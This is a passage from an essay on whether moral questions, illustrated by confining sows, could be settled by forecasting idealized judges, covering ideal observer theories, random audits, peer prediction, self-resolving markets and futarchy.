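Suppose a judge condemns confinement when w × S is greater than B. In this crude formula, S is the harm to the sows, B is the benefit of cheaper pork, and w is the weight the judge gives to a pig's harm compared with an equal harm to a person. A fully informed judge knows S and B. If they are 10 and 4, the judge will condemn confinement if w is above 0.4, but can't work out what w should be from facts about ulcers, prices or pig brains.

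Consistency doesn't either, since a judge who uses 0.8 for dogs and 0.1 for pigs can lower the figure for dogs instead of raising the one for pigs. A sadist could have a negative w, and so count the sows' suffering in favour of confinement. Learning about more ulcers would strengthen this judge's support for it. Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal might exclude the sadist, but in Elizabethan London it was normal to pay to watch dogs attack chained bears.

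Smith hoped that argument would lead ideal reasoners to agree. In 2024 he conceded that his case for this had failed, because of a problem Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had raised in 2010. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, for whom a sow's suffering counts directly, while Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who asks which principles people could justify to one another and may struggle to account for that suffering.

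At most one of these reasoners can be ideal, and it should be the one who started from credible premises. But Smith would have to know already what is desirable to say which premises are credible. In 1994 he tried to exclude reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he could not define those faults without presupposing the conclusions that ideal reasoners would reach. His concession is strong evidence that the problem is hard, since he had spent decades on the theory and had good reason to want a solution.

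Smith now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A parasite is a better parasite the more successfully it feeds on its host, and an agent is a better agent the better it knows the world and satisfies its desires. Smith believes that this standard leads to moral requirements for every agent capable of reflection. The rest of his argument has much to establish, because a very good parasite, in his own example, is very bad for its host, and a sadist can be good at satisfying desires. Kangaroos, magpies and sharks are agents in Smith's sense, so a sow presumably is as well, but that does not yet determine what people owe her.

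### Wise and fair judges

Requiring the judges to be wise, fair and compassionate excludes the sadist, but forecasters must then decide whether a wise and compassionate person could accept confining pigs. Those who think confinement is cruel will say no. Those who think it is acceptable will say yes, because a wise person keeps concern for pigs in proportion. Both groups will forecast a verdict in their own favour, and they can't resolve that disagreement without settling the original dispute.

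Theories that draw on virtue face the same difficulty. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, argues that the most plausible ideal observer theory will incorporate features of virtue theory, and vice versa. Anyone who applies such a theory to the pigs needs to know which traits are virtues, and whether indifference to a sow is a vice.

Ethical assumptions can also enter a description unnoticed. Rawls required sympathetic knowledge of "human interests", so a judge could qualify without imagining the life of a sow. If the organiser changes the phrase to "the interests of everyone who can suffer", the judge must consider the sow's interests as carefully as the judge's own. This change raises w from a possible 0 towards 1, which is enough to reverse the verdict when S is 10 and B is 4.

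Ben-Moshe accepts that the definition must include some ethics and tries to keep the amount small. He builds on the eighteenth-century economist and philosopher Adam Smith, who imagined an "impartial spectator", a well-informed third person with no stake in the case. Ben-Moshe assumes that morality involves impartiality but leaves open whose interests it covers. He argues that even slaveholders thought a dispute between two slaveholders called for an impartial judge, and that they could come to consider the slaves' interests too by learning more about them and imagining their lives.

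Ben-Moshe illustrates this with John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton wrote that he had often slept safely in African towns with only a mat for a door. He drew on his experience to deny the common claim that African parents sold their children, and he appealed to English mothers to think of the infants on the ships. As with the surgeons who learned that newborns feel pain, new facts can bring more individuals under a rule that people already accept. But Newton already had first-hand knowledge of the slave ships when he commanded them, so that knowledge can't have been enough to turn him against the trade.

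Pig farming is a harder test than slavery. In Ben-Moshe's account, the slaveholder eventually comes to see the slaves as fellow human beings, but no amount of learning will lead a farmer to see a pig that way. Someone therefore has to decide whether impartiality should extend beyond humans. Adam Smith called the spectator "the representative of mankind", which seems to favour limiting it to humans, but a critic of pig farming will ask for a reason for that limit.

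The dilemma is less severe for conditions that both sides would accept before they know the verdict. A defender and an opponent of confinement could agree that the judges should spend a week in the barns, know what researchers have found about sows and earn no money from pork. These conditions may rest on ethical assumptions, such as that self-interest distorts moral judgment, but neither side disputes them. The defender would not agree in advance that the judges should give a pig's suffering as much weight as a person's. The organiser could include that condition anyway, and forecasters would then estimate whether confinement is wrong if a pig's suffering matters that much. The answer would still be useful, because people are often mistaken about what their own principles imply.

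### One mind and every experience

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether one mind could hold and compare all the experiences that full information requires. A judge comparing the life of a third-generation pig farmer with that of someone who grew up with a pet pig needs to know what each life is like, as well as the facts about it. The judge could live as the farmer and then as the pet owner, but a pet owner who remembers slaughtering pigs for a living is not having the ordinary experience of a pet owner.

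The judge could instead forget the farmer's life before starting the other one and recover both sets of memories at the end. Nobody knows how a mind with both would react, or whether reversing the order of the lives would change its reaction. The sow's own life poses an even harder problem, because a judge who experienced it exactly as she does could not think about ethics during it and would afterwards have to interpret memories that no human mind had formed.

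People do make rough comparisons of this kind. Someone who has been both a nurse and a teacher can often say sensibly which job was better. A realist needs only judges who are more reliable than we are, and a week in the barns may make someone a better judge even if complete information is impossible. The objection does more damage to a response-dependent view that requires full information, because a reaction that no mind could have can't be what makes confinement wrong.

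Less demanding versions avoid some of the trouble. Ben-Moshe's spectator needs only the knowledge that the case requires, though Ben-Moshe concedes that a complicated political decision might require more than a person can handle. The organiser could also divide the experiences among the members of a panel, but the panel would then need a rule for combining its members' verdicts, and the members might disagree because each had experienced a different life.

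### Why improve the judges at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If moral facts are independent of the judges, there is a reason to prefer better-informed judges, since they may be better at detecting those facts. If the judges' reactions create the moral facts, this reason disappears, and preferring informed judges to ignorant ones starts to look arbitrary. Similarly, people have a good reason to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch, and a fresh battery helps the watch show it accurately. They would not have this reason if the watch's reading determined the time, because a watch with a flat battery would be right too.

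Sobel replied in 2009 that information helps people understand more accurately what an option would be like. That seems right. Someone who approves of keeping sows indoors while picturing deep straw is not reacting to the stalls the sows are actually kept in, and information can correct that. But this does not justify conditions such as dispassion or coherence, since an angry person with conflicting desires may picture the stalls accurately. Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remained.

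Ben-Moshe appeals instead to how people already justify moral claims. People approve and disapprove of one another's conduct. They notice that some spectators are ignorant or have something to gain, and come to care more about the approval of spectators who are informed and impartial. Imagining an ideal spectator continues this practice. Enoch had anticipated this appeal and objected that people also treat moral questions as having objective answers, which favours realism. Ben-Moshe answers that ordinary practice needs only a standard that no individual or group can set by their own approval, and by which everyone might be wrong. An ideal spectator could provide one. Ben-Moshe admits that this does not refute the realist.

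Realists can use the analogy with the watch, but people know that batteries matter because they have compared watches with better clocks, and nobody has compared informed judges with the moral facts. Rawls's choice of traits suggests an indirect argument that intelligence, knowledge and an open mind probably help in ethics because they help in subjects where people can check the answers. This is a reasonable induction and perhaps the best argument a realist has. It is weaker for sympathy, which subjects such as geology don't require. Rawls defended sympathy by saying that people believe it is necessary for fair decisions, but that belief is already partly ethical.

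### Many ideal selves

Joe Carlsmith has described his best guess about ethics as a view of this kind, on which what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value. In 2021 he set out his doubts about the view, mainly that there are many ways to idealize a person and no clear reason to privilege one of them. He has since helped write the constitution for Anthropic's AI system Claude, as he mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

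He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will probably regard it as brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight after reading it. The idea of full information doesn't settle whether the altruist's ideal self has read the book. A year's work in a slaughterhouse raises the same problem in the case of the pigs. It would give a judge a lot of information and might also make the judge less disturbed by animal suffering. Some people would say the judge had gained a sense of proportion, and others would say the judge had gone numb.

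A judge with all the information would need a mind far beyond any human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors and can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith. This being may have discovered something precious or simply become alien, and Carlsmith has no way to tell which. Making the judges more ideal can therefore weaken an ordinary person's grounds for trusting them.

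People's current preferences often cannot settle which idealization to use, because people are torn about that too. A farmer may wish to be both more compassionate and less sentimental, and these wishes lead to different ideal selves. Asking which idealization an ideal self would choose is circular, and it rules out very little, since a successful brainwashing can make the person approve of it. More checking does not solve the problem either. If ten copies of a person deliberate for a thousand years and another ten check every step, someone can always ask why there were not a hundred copies or a million years.

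Lukas Gloor describes the practical choices in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He imagines a comfortable retreat where a person can think for as long as they like, with an AI adviser and simulated experiments. The retreat's designer has to decide whether the person should have company, because either loneliness or sympathy for friends' values could distort the result. The order of the arguments and the adviser's wording could also affect it. The outside world is paused during the retreat, so there are no factory farms to shut down, and Gloor suspects that people would be less likely to commit to causes that feel urgent in real life. Some critics of pig farming would say that such a calm judge was missing something important.

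If small changes in the procedure led a person to very different values, Gloor would call that person's values under-defined, meaning that there is no uniquely correct way to identify them. If a forecaster were asked what this person would conclude about pigs after ideal reflection, there would be no right answer.

### Relying on what the judges agree about

One reply is to use only the conclusions that many idealizations share. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, and none of the plausible ones would want to torture cats. Doing either would therefore be a mistake for him, even if the selves disagreed about everything else. Rawls similarly requires that competent judges agree, and Yudkowsky requires that people's wishes cohere. Ben-Moshe cites a view that Thomas Carson described in 1984, on which moral questions have objectively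 correct answers only where ideal observers would agree.

An organiser could list the acceptable idealizations, then accept a claim if the judges would affirm it under all of them, reject it if they would deny it under all of them, and otherwise give no verdict. The result depends on which idealizations are listed. If the list includes the consistent sadist, the judges no longer agree even about torturing cats, but removing the sadist for being cruel is an ethical judgment.

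Accepting a large majority instead of unanimity makes the result depend on how the organiser counts idealizations. Suppose the list has two idealizations and the judges would condemn confinement under only one of them, so the share in favour of condemnation is 50%. The organiser then divides that idealization into nine versions, which present the same arguments in different orders. If the judges would condemn confinement under all nine, the share rises to 90%, although the organiser has found no new reason to condemn confinement.

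Agreement may also reflect a common starting point. If all the idealized judges began as people who grew up eating pork, they may share a blind spot that more information would not remove. Agreement among judges from very different cultures would be better evidence, just as independent witnesses are better than witnesses who have talked to one another. Smith's original requirement of agreement among all possible ideal reasoners would rule out agreement that depends on a shared starting point, but nobody has shown that all such reasoners would agree.

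In the pig case, a list of idealizations applied to ordinary people would probably produce some agreement. The judges would condemn giving sows ulcers for no benefit, and probably also keeping them in stalls if better housing cost no more. They might well disagree about whether cheaper pork justifies the harm, which is the main point people already dispute. The method could do more where a dispute depends on a factual mistake. If some people defend stalls because they believe sows do not mind them, judges with very different values could still agree that this defence fails.

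People may also reject a verdict. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject such a self, and he now prefers to treat ideal selves as possible advisers with no final authority. Similarly, if ideal judges approved of keeping pigs in constant agony, most people would conclude that the judges had been described badly and would change the description.

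That may be reasonable, but it means people are using their present moral judgments to check the proxy. Engineers can't make a fallen bridge stand by revising their definition of a collapse. The organiser can create some of the same constraint by publishing the description of the judges before anyone makes a forecast and refusing to change it afterwards. The forecasters would then know whose verdict they had to predict, although the judges would still be hypothetical.

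## How can forecasters be scored on a verdict that nobody will deliver?

Ideal deliberators will never deliver a verdict, so an organiser who asks forecasters to predict one has nothing to score the forecasts against. The organiser could instead have real people deliberate at length on a few questions, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. Or the organiser could do without a verdict and pay forecasters according to how their answers compare with other people's.

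### Audit by lottery

Suppose the organiser has 1,000 ethical questions. A slow judgment, the verdict a person reaches after extended thought and research, takes 40 hours per question. Judging all of them would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person. The organiser instead collects forecasts on all 1,000 questions, draws 50 at random and pays for slow judgments on those 50. This takes 2,000 hours, or about one year of work. The other 950 questions never get a verdict, only forecasts from people whose accuracy the organiser has measured on the 50.

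A proper scoring rule still works under the lottery. A 5% chance of an audit multiplies every expected Brier score by 0.05, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to get honest answers that nobody can check, makes the same point about studies that other scientists may or may not repeat.

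Effort is harder to preserve, because a small chance of an audit reduces the expected reward for research. Suppose the organiser pays $1,000 for each point of improvement in the Brier score, and ten hours of research would improve a forecaster's expected score from 0.20 to 0.15. The research earns an expected $50 if an audit is certain, but only $2.50 if the chance is 5%. Multiplying the payments by twenty would restore the $50 at the same expected cost as certain audits, but forecasters' earnings would then depend heavily on whether an audit happens. Forecasters who dislike risk may then report probabilities they don't believe, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for people who want to maximise their average payment.

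Fifty audits also measure skill only roughly. If a forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 from question to question, the average over 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.035. That is small enough to distinguish a forecaster whose true average is 0.15 from one who always answers 0.5 and so scores 0.25, but not from one whose true average is 0.17.

Ozzie Gooen, who has built forecasting tools, calls this arrangement prediction-augmented evaluation. In Gooen's example, people predict the scores a trusted reviewer would give to 100 research papers. The reviewer has time to read only ten, which are drawn at random at the end of the month. Gooen also considers letting the reviewer choose the papers with the most doubtful predictions. This would use the reviewer's time better, but forecasters might neglect any paper they expected the reviewer to skip.

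In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen asks how an organiser should divide a budget between forecasters and judges, and suspects that the organiser can save money on the judges. Gooen's example is a policy's effect on national income, but in ethics a cheaper evaluation changes what the forecasters are predicting. If the judges spend two hours on a question about pigs instead of 40, forecasters will do best by predicting the prejudices people still have after two hours.

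Forecasters can also help the judges by writing up the arguments and evidence they have found. Gooen expects this to save time and perhaps improve the verdicts, but warns that it could bias them. A forecaster who has predicted that the judges will condemn confinement earns more if they do, and so has a reason to leave out the best arguments on the other side. To limit this bias, the organiser could have people with no stake in the result prepare the material.

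Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed using bets to decide which disputes a judge should hear. Suppose an opponent and a defender of confinement each think they have more than a two-thirds chance of convincing the judge. Each will accept a bet that wins $1 if the judge agrees with them and loses $2 if not. The judge takes both bets, collects $2 from the loser, pays $1 to the winner and keeps $1 whatever the verdict. The two sides raise the stakes until they agree on the odds or the judge's profit covers the time needed to hear the case. They can also bet on smaller claims, such as how many sows develop ulcers, so that the judge only has to hear part of the argument.

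If the two sides agree on the odds from the start, the judge accepts those odds without hearing anything. This is a serious weakness for ethics. Two Europeans in 1700 who both expected a judge to approve of slavery would have had nothing to bet about, so the judge would never have considered the question. Choosing questions by lottery would at least have put it before the judge occasionally.

### Predicting slow judgments by machine

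The forecasters in an audit could be AI systems, but an early attempt to build such systems had difficulty collecting enough human judgments. Ought, a research organisation that works on machine-assisted reasoning, says on its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single slow judgment might take five hours, so collecting enough examples to train a system requires a great many hours of human work. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce that work by collecting many quick guesses and only a few slow judgments, so that an algorithm could learn when the quick guess was a good guide to the slow judgment.

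Volunteers did two tasks. In one, Fermi estimation, they used what they already knew to work out rough answers to questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with the help of a search engine. They gave each answer as a probability and could revise it twice.

| | Fermi estimation | Political fact-checking |
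|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium judgment | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow judgment | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Judgments collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

The researchers then hid most of the slow judgments from their algorithms, much as an audit leaves most questions without a verdict. On Fermi questions, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.112 with slow judgments for only 3% of the training cases, compared with 0.098 with all of them and 0.138 for always predicting 50%. On political statements, the figures were 0.127, 0.123 and 0.137.

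These results are weak evidence that a small audit works almost as well as a full one. Evans and colleagues judged their dataset a poor testbed, mainly because the slow judgments differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped, so an algorithm could do fairly well by assuming that people would hardly change their minds. Evans and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled, and there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn much from the wording. Another task asked researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, which is closer to a value judgment, but it attracted too few volunteers. Ought has since discontinued the app that collected the data.

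The researchers calculated the error of a hypothetical predictor who knew every correct answer and expected every participant to give it with full confidence. The error was 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political statements, far worse than predicting 50% every time. It fell to about 0.11 on both tasks when the predictor instead used the average answer that people gave to true statements and to false ones. Knowing the truth therefore helped only after allowing for how often people miss it. Similarly, someone who somehow knew that confinement was wrong could score worse in an audit than someone who was good at predicting the judges.

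The language models of 2018 were too weak to use the questions' wording. Today's models can research a politician's claim or read the literature on pig welfare, so the 2018 error figures don't show how well they could do. A better test would record people's first reactions and their verdicts after 40 hours, and score a model on the cases where people changed their minds. In 2018, people had at most eight minutes per question. The judges would have to work without the model's help, since its forecasts might otherwise come true only because it had persuaded them.

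### What a 40-hour verdict is evidence of

Because the organiser draws the 50 audited questions at random, a forecaster's average score on them is a fair estimate of their average score on all 1,000. But that score measures how well the forecaster predicts what these judges conclude after 40 hours. None of the 50 questions comes with an ideal verdict, so the sample can't be used to estimate how close the forecasts or the judges come to one. To treat the score as evidence about ideal verdicts, the organiser needs the bridge premise that 40 hours of thought bring these judges closer to what ideal deliberators would say.

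The organiser can test part of this premise by giving the same question to two separate panels. If each panel has a chance q of condemning a practice, they will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The best expected Brier score for a forecaster who knows q is q(1 − q), half the disagreement rate. So if pairs of panels disagree on 30% of the questions, even a forecaster who knows q for every question can expect to average no better than 0.15. The disagreement also shows that many verdicts depend on who sat on the panel, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as the ideal verdict.

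Another check is to have judges spend 400 hours on each of five audited questions, which would double the total hours the audit takes. If they reverse two of the five verdicts, 40 hours was probably too short. If they reverse none, that is only weak evidence that 40 hours was enough, because even if longer deliberation would reverse 45% of all verdicts, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no reversals in five cases. A verdict can also survive longer deliberation because the judges still share the mistake they started with.

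In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines having a few days to answer a question, with access to a function J that answers any question. R[J] is the set of answers he would give with J's help. If R[J] = J, further reflection changes nothing, and Christiano says that J reflects his considered judgment. A forecaster could try to predict such a J's answer about the pigs.

At least one such J always exists if its answers can be random, but there may be several. Suppose a person trusts J completely on ethics. They will condemn confinement if J condemns it and defend it if J defends it, so both versions of J satisfy R[J] = J. The condition excludes any J whose mistakes the person would notice and correct, but in ethics the worry is about mistakes that people do not notice.

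### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Organisers could use peer prediction when they cannot afford even a small audit, or when they want to forecast the verdict of judges who will not exist for a century. Peer prediction methods pay people by comparing their reports with other people's reports, without needing a known answer. Lehmann's review covers more than 25 such methods.

The simplest method is to pay two people when their answers match. This can reward people for hiding what they know. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx should answer "lynx", because the other person probably won't recognise the species. People can also agree on an answer without looking at the question. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested a more elaborate form of peer prediction in a simple repeated game. Players soon settled on untruthful answers that paid better, and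 a control group with a fixed payment was more honest. But the game made it easy to settle on such answers, and answering honestly took no effort. A fixed payment would probably do worse if people had to work to find the answer.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If respondents predict on average that 25% will condemn confinement, and 40% do, those who condemned it earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think, so someone who condemns confinement will usually expect others to underestimate how common that view is. This gives them a reason to state it honestly. The method requires a large group and a fixed list of answers, and it has equilibria in which people do at least as well by colluding.

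Most experiments on the truth serum didn't explain the scoring and just told people that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people who could donate part of their earnings gave away 44%, while people who were only asked what they would give said 77%. Among those also told that honest answers would earn the most, the figure was 47%. This is useful for ethics, where people may say what sounds virtuous. But the result mostly shows that people respond to the announcement, which an organiser could make without using the truth serum.

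In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good track records into separate groups and paying each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best guess about that group's median is their best guess about the truth.

In a randomised experiment, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by chance. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better and 0 is the control group's mean.

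| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against the panel did as well on central forecasts as people scored against the outcome, and slightly worse on the full range. They did better than the control group on both. This is the best result for any of these methods, but it depended on a panel whose members were competing to predict real outcomes. Lehmann points out that participants may have treated the panel as a close stand-in for the truth. Nobody can assemble a similar panel for ethics, because there is no record of correct ethical forecasts.

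Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies, or bundles of policies, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates were fairly similar. That might reflect a shared understanding of epidemics or shared mistakes, since nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government never adopted. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for other questions that are hard to score objectively, including long-range scenarios.

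Karger and colleagues discuss the danger that forecasters will match one another without working carefully. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win only if all three agree. A lazy guess gives 0, a quick web search gives 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works carefully, and that careful work leads everyone to 500 million, the other two must also work carefully to win.

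It is doubtful that careful thought leads everyone to the same answer in ethics. Michael Smith imagines two philosophers who both work carefully and reach opposite conclusions about what matters. If forecasters don't expect careful thinkers to agree, the easiest thing for them to match is the prevailing opinion.

A forecaster with an unusual insight has a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works well for an article because people can see its relevance once someone finds it. An argument against slavery in 1700 might have reached all 50 members of a team and persuaded three. The median would not have moved, and anyone who agreed with the argument would have scored higher by predicting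 that it would fail to persuade the others.

### A market that resolves itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster in a sequence as the stand-in for the truth. In a market on whether ideal deliberators would condemn confinement, the steps are as follows:

1. The market starts with a probability, say 0.5. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, add what they know and report a new probability.
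2. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α.
3. When it closes, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else receives a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.

If a forecaster moves the probability from q₀ to q and the last forecaster says r, the payment is

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose someone moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. If the last forecaster says 0.8, the payment is 0.8 × ln(1.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.6), or about +0.17. If the last forecaster says 0.3, it is about −0.26. The move earns money if the final forecast is above about 0.60.

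Because the closing is random, nobody knows whether they will be last, so everyone has a reason to take their forecast seriously. If the organiser wants an average of 90 scored forecasters and 10 paid a flat fee, they set α to 1/100. Each person then has about a 10% chance of receiving the flat fee. Without the gap of k people between a scored forecaster and the last one, a forecaster might exaggerate to mislead the person whose answer determines the payment. When enough new information arrives in between, exaggerating has little effect on the final forecast, and the forecaster loses more than they gain by it.

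Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this works under five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this about one another.
- They share a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different forecasts, so others can work out what a forecaster knew.
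- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's private information says nothing further about another's.
- Everyone has at least a minimum amount of information, and nobody's information is nearly decisive.

If k is large enough, honest reporting is then a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest, and updates rationally on their forecasts, will lose money on average by lying. There are other equilibria, so the theorem does not show that people will end up in this one. In one, everyone repeats the starting probability and earns nothing, because ln(1) = 0, but nobody can gain by being the only one to change their forecast. In another, everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible, and call for experiments.

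Experiments on simpler markets, which also pay out at the closing price, have had mixed results. According to Lehmann, Ahlstrom-Vij found in 2020 that such markets predicted the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary prediction markets. But many participants failed a comprehension test, so they may have behaved as if they were in an ordinary market. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues found that self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Lehmann concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using peer prediction methods in policy or business.

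### When the forecasters share an upbringing

A common prior is a strong assumption even for factual questions, and Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start from very different priors. In ethics, much of the disagreement is about the priors themselves. A pig farmer and an animal rights campaigner may know the same facts about sows and still give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 that ideal deliberators would condemn confining them. When the campaigner reports 0.9, the farmer can't tell whether it reflects something the campaigner discovered or just the campaigner's prior.

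The independence assumption causes more trouble. Suppose ten people each have a 70% chance of being right about whether confinement is wrong, the prior probability that confinement is wrong is 0.5, and all ten condemn it. If their opinions are independent given the truth, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If all ten absorbed the same opinion from the same culture, their agreement counts as one opinion, and the odds are 7 to 3. A forecaster who treats the opinions as independent in the second case will be almost certain when the evidence justifies only 70% confidence.

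The payments would not reveal this mistake, because they depend only on forecasts. Suppose people's opinions about pigs are independent once we know what their culture teaches, but not once we know the moral truth. Then the culture's teaching meets the mathematical condition for the true answer. Forecasters could report honestly, agree closely and be paid well while the market estimated what their culture teaches. Recruiting people from many cultures would help, but they would be less likely to share a common prior.

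Trials on philosophical questions have not resolved these doubts. Lehmann describes a 2023 experiment in which Schoenegger paid some participants a fixed amount and told others that the truth serum would reward honest answers. The two groups' answers differed significantly on four of seven questions. A 2022 follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen, with different questions, found no effect. The positive result shows that the incentive changed what people said, but nobody could check whether the new answers were closer to the truth. Lehmann also doubts that people answering philosophical questions receive imperfect information about a shared truth at all.

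An organiser can combine peer prediction with an audit. Srinivasan and colleagues mention placing trusted forecasters at the end of a market, and 40-hour judges could take that place in a random 5% of markets. Suppose a forecaster expects the judges to give a probability of 0.9 and an ordinary last forecaster to say 0.5. The best report is the expected final answer, which is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.52. If the others reason in the same way, the ordinary final answer will also be 0.52, which raises the best report to 0.54. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0.9, but it takes about 14 rounds to get halfway, to 0.7. If the organiser makes payments twenty times larger in audited markets, the first round leads to about 0.71.

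## What does voting on values and betting on beliefs settle?

Traders don't need a stand-in for an ideal verdict if they bet on something officials will later measure. In futarchy, they would bet on how policies would affect the measure of welfare voters have chosen. Robin Hanson's slogan for this is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

### How futarchy would choose a policy

Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a paper he first drafted in 2000 and published in a journal in 2013, says that futarchy seems attractive if we accept three assumptions:

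- Democracies fail largely because they do not bring together enough of the information that people already have.
- Speculative markets, in which people profit by buying low and selling high, are the best general institutions we know for bringing it together.
- We can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable.

For the second assumption, Hanson cites research in which betting markets came closer to the results of American presidential elections than major opinion polls did in 451 of 596 comparisons. For the third, he points out that Swedes are clearly more satisfied with their lives, on average, than Ethiopians. But it is much harder to say whether a country with cheap pork is better off than one with healthier sows.

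Elected representatives would define the measure. They might start with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. Hanson mentions that they might also want to include foreigners and animals. Suppose they adopt the following measure:

W = (1 − w) × H + w × A

H is an index of human welfare and A is an index of farm animals' welfare, both from 0 to 100. The voters' representatives choose w, the weight given to animals. If H is 70, A is 20 and w is 0.1, then W is 65.

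When someone proposes a ban on confinement, the organisers open two markets in a contract that pays one cent for each point of W in 2040. They cancel all trades in the first market and return the money if the ban fails, and do the same in the second if it passes. Traders in the first market therefore only have to think about futures with a ban. A trader who expects W to be 67 in those futures and buys a contract for 64 cents will earn three cents if the ban passes and the trader is right, and will lose nothing if the ban fails.

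The ban becomes law if the price in the first market is clearly higher than in the second. Hanson's example of a clear difference is a gap of at least twice the difference between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. In 2040, official agencies measure W, and the contracts that still stand pay out. Nobody measures what W would have been under the rejected policy.

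### The number that traders cannot supply

Suppose traders agree that a ban would lower the human index by 2, because pork would cost more, and raise the animal index by 10. The change in W is then −2(1 − w) + 10w, or 12w − 2, so the ban passes only if w is more than one sixth. The table shows the result for different weights if H would be 70 and A would be 20 without the ban.

| Weight on animals (w) | W without the ban | W with the ban | Change | Result |
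|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 68 | −2 | Ban fails |
| 0.1 | 65 | 64.2 | −0.8 | Ban fails |
| 0.3 | 55 | 56.6 | +1.6 | Ban passes |
| 0.5 | 45 | 49 | +4 | Ban passes |

Traders make money by estimating the two effects accurately, but they earn nothing for having a better view of what w should be. If the representatives set w at 0, even a trader who thinks confinement is monstrous will profit by betting that a ban would lower W. Most of the ethical dispute about the pigs is about w, which the representatives set by vote.

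Markets could still resolve part of the dispute. If traders learned that a ban would raise the animal index by only 6, the threshold would rise from one sixth to one quarter. If they learned that the gain would be 18, the threshold would fall to one tenth. People who put w between 0.1 and 0.25 therefore have good reason to care what the traders find out, while those who put it at 0.02 or 0.6 can consistently ignore it.

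The weight also has no clear meaning until someone decides what a point on each index represents. Suppose officials rescale the animal index so that the same improvement in the sows' lives counts as 5 points instead of 10. The threshold rises to two sevenths, or about 0.29. With w at 0.2, a ban that would have passed now fails, although the voters' values and the ban's benefit to the sows haven't changed. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how much pigs count, even though it looks like a technical decision.

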